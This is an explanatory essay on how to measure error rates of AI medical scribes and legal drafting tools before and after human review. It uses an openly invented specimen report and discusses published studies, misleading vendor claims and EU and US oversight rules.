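The report below describes an imaginary AI scribe at an imaginary group of clinics, with invented figures. Software picked 400 drafts at random. Doctors reviewed them as usual and marked any errors, while experts separately checked the unedited drafts against the recordings. Two auditors then checked 600 signed notes that began as AI drafts and 600 that doctors had written themselves, without knowing which were which.

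| Item | Entry (all figures invented) |
| --- | --- |
| System and dates | Scribe X, version 4.2, default settings, 1 March to 31 May |
| Outputs covered | 12,000 drafts from face-to-face consultations in English |
| Unit and review standard | Share of notes with at least one error or omission that could change a patient's care (full standard attached) |
| Raw error rate | 60 of 400 drafts: 15% (95% interval 12% to 19%) |
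| Perceived error rate | Doctors marked 48 of the same 400 drafts: 12% (9% to 16%) |
| Residual error rate | 33 of 600 signed notes: 5.5% (3.8% to 7.6%) |
| Errors that could cause severe harm | 12 of 400 drafts: 3.0% (1.6% to 5.2%); 5 of 600 signed notes: 0.8% (0.3% to 1.9%) |
| Catch rate | 40 of 60 wrong drafts: 67% |
| False-rejection rate | 8 of 340 correct drafts: 2.4% |
| Yield | 97%; doctors discarded the other 3% and wrote those notes themselves |
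| Reviewers | 45 family doctors, each reviewing notes of their own consultations |
| Review time | Median of 3 minutes per draft |
| Errors that auditors missed | One auditor found 27 errors and the other 24, with 18 in common; estimated total 36, or 6.0% |
| Signed notes written without AI | 42 of 600: 7.0% (5.1% to 9.3%); same doctors, dates and standard |

With this much detail, a reader can check whether the figures are consistent. In 1,000 drafts, about 150 are wrong, and doctors miss about 50 of those. They discard 30 drafts, so 970 go into use, and the audit's residual rate of 5.5% means about 53 of these are wrong. The extra three could be errors that doctors noticed but didn't fix, or sampling error. If the audit had reported a residual rate of 1%, or about ten wrong notes, the reader would have good reason to suspect that the auditors had missed many errors.

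The dates are necessary because a version number may be missing or uninformative. *One note in three* couldn't get a version identifier for any of the three scribes it tested, so it could only report when the notes were collected, some in June and the rest in August 2026. Williams cites evidence that a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same.

The description of the inputs matters for a similar reason. Williams points out that a result from clean text doesn't carry over to a 500-page scanned record. A clinic that sees most of its patients by telephone or through an interpreter should not expect the same 15% raw error rate from Scribe X.

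### Three misleading versions

A salesperson could give a very different impression of Scribe X with statements that are all true.

| Claim | What a reader may conclude | What the specimen report shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Scribe X scored 98% on a benchmark of recorded consultations." | 2% of notes are wrong. | 15% of drafts and 5.5% of signed notes have an error that could change care. |
| "Doctors signed over 11,000 notes, and we received only 24 complaints." | 0.2% of notes are wrong. | About 640 of the signed notes have such an error. |
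| "Only 5.5% of notes have an important error. Patients can now use Scribe X to record their own appointments." | Patients will get a wrong note 5.5% of the time. | 15% of notes are wrong before a doctor reviews them. |

In the first claim, the benchmark scored individual facts from clear recordings, and each note contains dozens of facts.

The second claim is based only on errors that someone noticed and reported. The published study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* comes close to the same mistake. It describes 494 notes as "analyzed for safety", but the analysis was a survey in which clinicians rated the drafts. They gave 86.6% of the notes a 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy. These ratings are useful evidence that the clinicians were satisfied, but they can't reveal errors the clinicians missed.

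The third claim advertises a product to people who aren't doctors, using a rate that depends on doctors. A patient who reads "twice daily" can't easily know that the doctor said "once daily". If patients caught and fixed one error in ten, 13.5% of their notes would still be wrong, and the rate could be higher if they recorded appointments on a phone in a pocket. The same problem applies to legal tools sold to people who represent themselves, and Williams found no research on whether these people can judge the quality of AI-written legal documents. A developer should report a separate residual rate for each group of users, or give the raw rate to groups it hasn't tested.

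### Comparison with people working without AI

Whether a residual error rate of 5.5% is good depends on how many errors people would make without the AI. The comparison should use the same tasks, standard and review process for work done with and without the AI.

Suppose clerks write letters that nobody checks, and 9% contain errors. Their employer introduces AI drafts and hires someone to review them, and the error rate falls to 5%. If the same reviewer, spending the same time per letter, would have cut the clerks' error rate to 4%, then the improvement came from the review, and the AI made the letters slightly worse. The employer might still prefer the AI because it saves the clerks' time, so the comparison should include hours worked as well as errors.

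In the specimen report, the residual rate was 1.5 percentage points lower with the scribe than without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.2 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so the audit doesn't establish that the scribe reduces errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, auditors would need to check about 4,100 notes of each kind. However, the audit makes it unlikely that the scribe's notes are much worse, which may be enough for a clinic that mainly wants to save time. The clinic should also decide at random which consultations use the scribe, because doctors given the choice may use it mostly for simple cases.

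Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, compared AI and physician notes from the same 97 outpatient visits. It is the company Suki's study of its own AI scribe. The physicians had not been at the visits and wrote their notes from the same recordings and transcripts as the scribe. Two clinicians evaluated each note without knowing who or what had written it. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

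*One note in three* argues that if a measure flags a fifth of physicians' notes, its results depend as much on the measure as on the scribe. This is a good reason to distrust either figure as an absolute error rate. The difference between the two figures is more informative, because the same evaluators answered the same question about both kinds of note. Commercial bias is also unlikely to explain the difference, since it counts against the vendor's product.

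The bigger problem is that the AI notes were unedited drafts. The study therefore compares the error rate of raw AI output with that of physicians working alone, and can't show which notes would have been better after a clinician had reviewed and signed them. The physicians were also at a disadvantage, because in practice they would have examined the patient themselves.

Only one physician wrote the notes in each specialty, so five people represent all physicians. One evaluator in obstetrics and gynaecology preferred the physician's notes in 88% of cases, while one in cardiology preferred the AI notes in 70%. These results may reflect differences between the two physicians who wrote the notes more than differences between the specialties.

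The 31% and 20% come from a yes-or-no question about invented content, so they don't measure how many inventions a note contained, how serious they were, or what the note left out. The evaluators rated the AI notes as more thorough but less succinct, and a longer note has more statements that could be false. The sample was also unusual. Only 126 of the 930 visits that Palm and colleagues screened were eligible, partly because the recordings couldn't contain anything that identified the patient. The notes date from October 2024, so current AI scribes may do better.

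Despite the hallucinations, the evaluators preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a smaller study with only 18 pairs of notes, also found that AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for clinicians' notes) but slightly lower on accuracy. Both results suggest that an overall quality score is a poor substitute for an error rate.

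Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration, led by Ashok Reddy, ran an independent comparison of AI scribes and clinicians. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 11 scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary-care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing their source, and the human notes scored higher in all five cases. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, clinicians averaged 42.2 out of 50 on a chest-pain case, while the scribes averaged 34.8. On a back-pain case with background noise, clinicians averaged 43.8 and the scribes 20.3.

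This study gives stronger evidence than the vendor's that unedited AI notes are worse than clinicians' notes, since it covers more products and more human writers. But it also measured quality scores instead of error rates, and the scale may be unreliable. *One note in three* cites a 2017 study in which two sets of ratings of the same 220 emergency-department notes had a correlation of only 0.07. Averaging many raters' scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Contracts with the vendors prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual products, so a hospital can't use the study to choose one.

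Neither study examined AI notes after a clinician had edited them. Taylor Anderson, who led the earlier study of five scribe platforms, says in an article on The Hospitalist's website that no current research does. The closest comparison may be *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*, in which 47 medical students wrote up an encounter with a simulated patient both alone and with an AI draft. Their median score for the history of the patient's illness was 87.5 out of 100 either way. Their average score for the patient's main complaint was 59.6 with the AI draft and 69.1 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

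Axios, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that the AI drafts often left out details such as how long symptoms had lasted. The students were revising notes they had already written, so they were more likely to notice such gaps than a doctor who sees only the AI draft. They were also volunteers, and the study scored quality instead of counting errors.

Review time can also change the conclusion. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison of AI and human scribes in 710 emergency visits. Compared with human scribes, the AI produced notes of similar quality for adults and lower quality for children. Physicians using the AI wrote more of each note themselves and spent more time on notes. A hospital that looked only at the adult quality scores would have missed this extra work.

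### Who deserves credit for the residual rate

One objection to using the residual rate as evidence about an AI system is that it credits the system for its reviewers' skill. Doctors removed about two-thirds of Scribe X's errors, and good enough reviewers could make almost any system look reliable. The reviewers may also take the blame for what they miss. Williams explains that under New York's court rules, whoever signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever the AI tool produced. If a lawyer is responsible for the errors that get through, it seems unfair to credit the tool for the ones the lawyer caught.

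The reply is that evaluators should measure the final document, because that is what affects patients and courts. Systems also differ in how easy their errors are to catch. In Ahuja's study of financial documents, outputs with sources and confidence ratings were slightly less accurate than plain ones but needed about half as much review. Making errors easier to find improves the product, and the raw error rate doesn't reflect that improvement.

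I think the residual rate is the right measure of the whole process, but it is evidence about the system only when the same reviewers have also checked another system. Suppose System C has a raw error rate of 10%, System D has a rate of 4%, and reviewers correct every error they catch. System C's reviewers catch 90% of its errors, leaving a residual rate of 1%. System D's reviewers catch 50%, leaving 2%. System C seems better by residual rate, even though its raw error rate is higher.

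If the two teams swap systems and keep their catch rates, System C's residual rate rises to 5% and System D's falls to 0.4%, which means System C's apparent advantage was due to its reviewers. But if both teams catch 90% of System C's errors and 50% of System D's, perhaps because System C links every claim to its source, then System C does lead to better documents and its developer deserves the credit. Without the swap, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

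### Rates and single documents

Williams raises another objection, that an error rate can't establish whether a particular document is sound. In the document searches described earlier, a measured rate is good evidence because the legal standard is itself a rate. But a single invented case in a brief can bring sanctions, however good the lawyer's other briefs were. Williams also argues that a generated document is a particular piece of writing rather than a sample from a population, so statistical methods don't apply to it.

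The point about sanctions is right, because a lawyer can't defend an invented citation by showing that the firm's error rate is low. But the statistical point seems too strong. Hospitals can measure how often an operation leads to complications even though every patient is different. Similarly, if a firm produces 1,000 briefs with the same tool and review process, an evaluator can check a random sample and estimate how many contain an invented case. At a rate of 0.5%, the firm should expect about five such briefs, which would be a good reason to change the process even if nobody knows which briefs they are.

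Williams also wants researchers to publish failure rates for each legal task, so the disagreement is mainly about how lawyers should use those rates. One use is deciding how much of a tool's output to check. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, which Williams quotes, allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying" on the tool's results.

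An error rate is more useful for judging a particular document if it comes from similar documents. Suppose 2% of a firm's filings contain an invented case. The rate is 0.1% in the two-thirds of filings where someone looked up every citation, and 5.8% in the third where nobody did. The overall 2% greatly overestimates the risk for a filing in the first group and greatly underestimates it for one in the second.

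A lawyer doesn't need an error rate to tell whether a case is invented, because looking up the citation settles it. But even after a careful review, a lawyer can't be sure that a brief has no omissions or misread precedents, and the residual rate for similar briefs may be the best available estimate of the remaining risk.

### What rules on human oversight require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets overseers understand their capacities and limits, detect malfunctions and interpret their output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the systems and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

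These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed their original start date of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the stand-alone group includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An AI scribe will have to meet Article 14 only if the law classes it as high-risk.

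Article 14 requires that people be able to detect problems, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines when oversight counts as effective. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard the awareness requirement will be to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors trained in AI literacy still followed bad AI advice in the trial described earlier. Article 15 does require providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, but that is closer to a raw error rate than to the error rate after review.

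Technical standards could fill this gap by requiring planted-error tests or audits. The 2026 amendment calls for the Commission to request more standards for AI in products that other EU laws already cover. The European Union's stated reasons for this request include legal certainty and lower compliance costs, but not measuring the effect of oversight.

New York's model court rule, which individual judges can adopt, requires people to review AI-assisted filings carefully, and their signature certifies that they did. Williams points out that the signature doesn't show that the review worked. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Guidance for legal aid organisations in New York recommends tracking error rates, but Williams objects that this leaves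 the measurement to organisations with few resources, each using its own method.

The Coalition for Health AI, a US group that publishes guidance for hospitals and developers, comes closer to recommending the right measurements. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends counting clinically significant errors in both AI drafts and finalised notes. A hospital that counted both for the same notes would know how much its review reduced errors. The framework also recommends that clinicians review and sign 100% of AI notes, but a hospital could meet this target even if its clinicians signed every note without reading it.

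Two details of the framework need fixing. Its target is zero "known" clinically significant errors at sign-off, so a hospital could meet it by not checking for errors. Hospitals are also meant to compare the share of their notes that contain a significant error with a reference figure of 26.3%, but in Anderson and colleagues' study that figure was the share of key elements that were missing or wrong. Because the two percentages measure different things, a hospital in which 20% of notes had a significant error might think it was doing better than the scribes in that study.

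None of these rules or guidelines requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Government auditors do check SNAP food-assistance payments after caseworkers have approved them. The audits measure the residual error rate, whether the errors came from a person or an AI tool, but not how much human review affected that rate.
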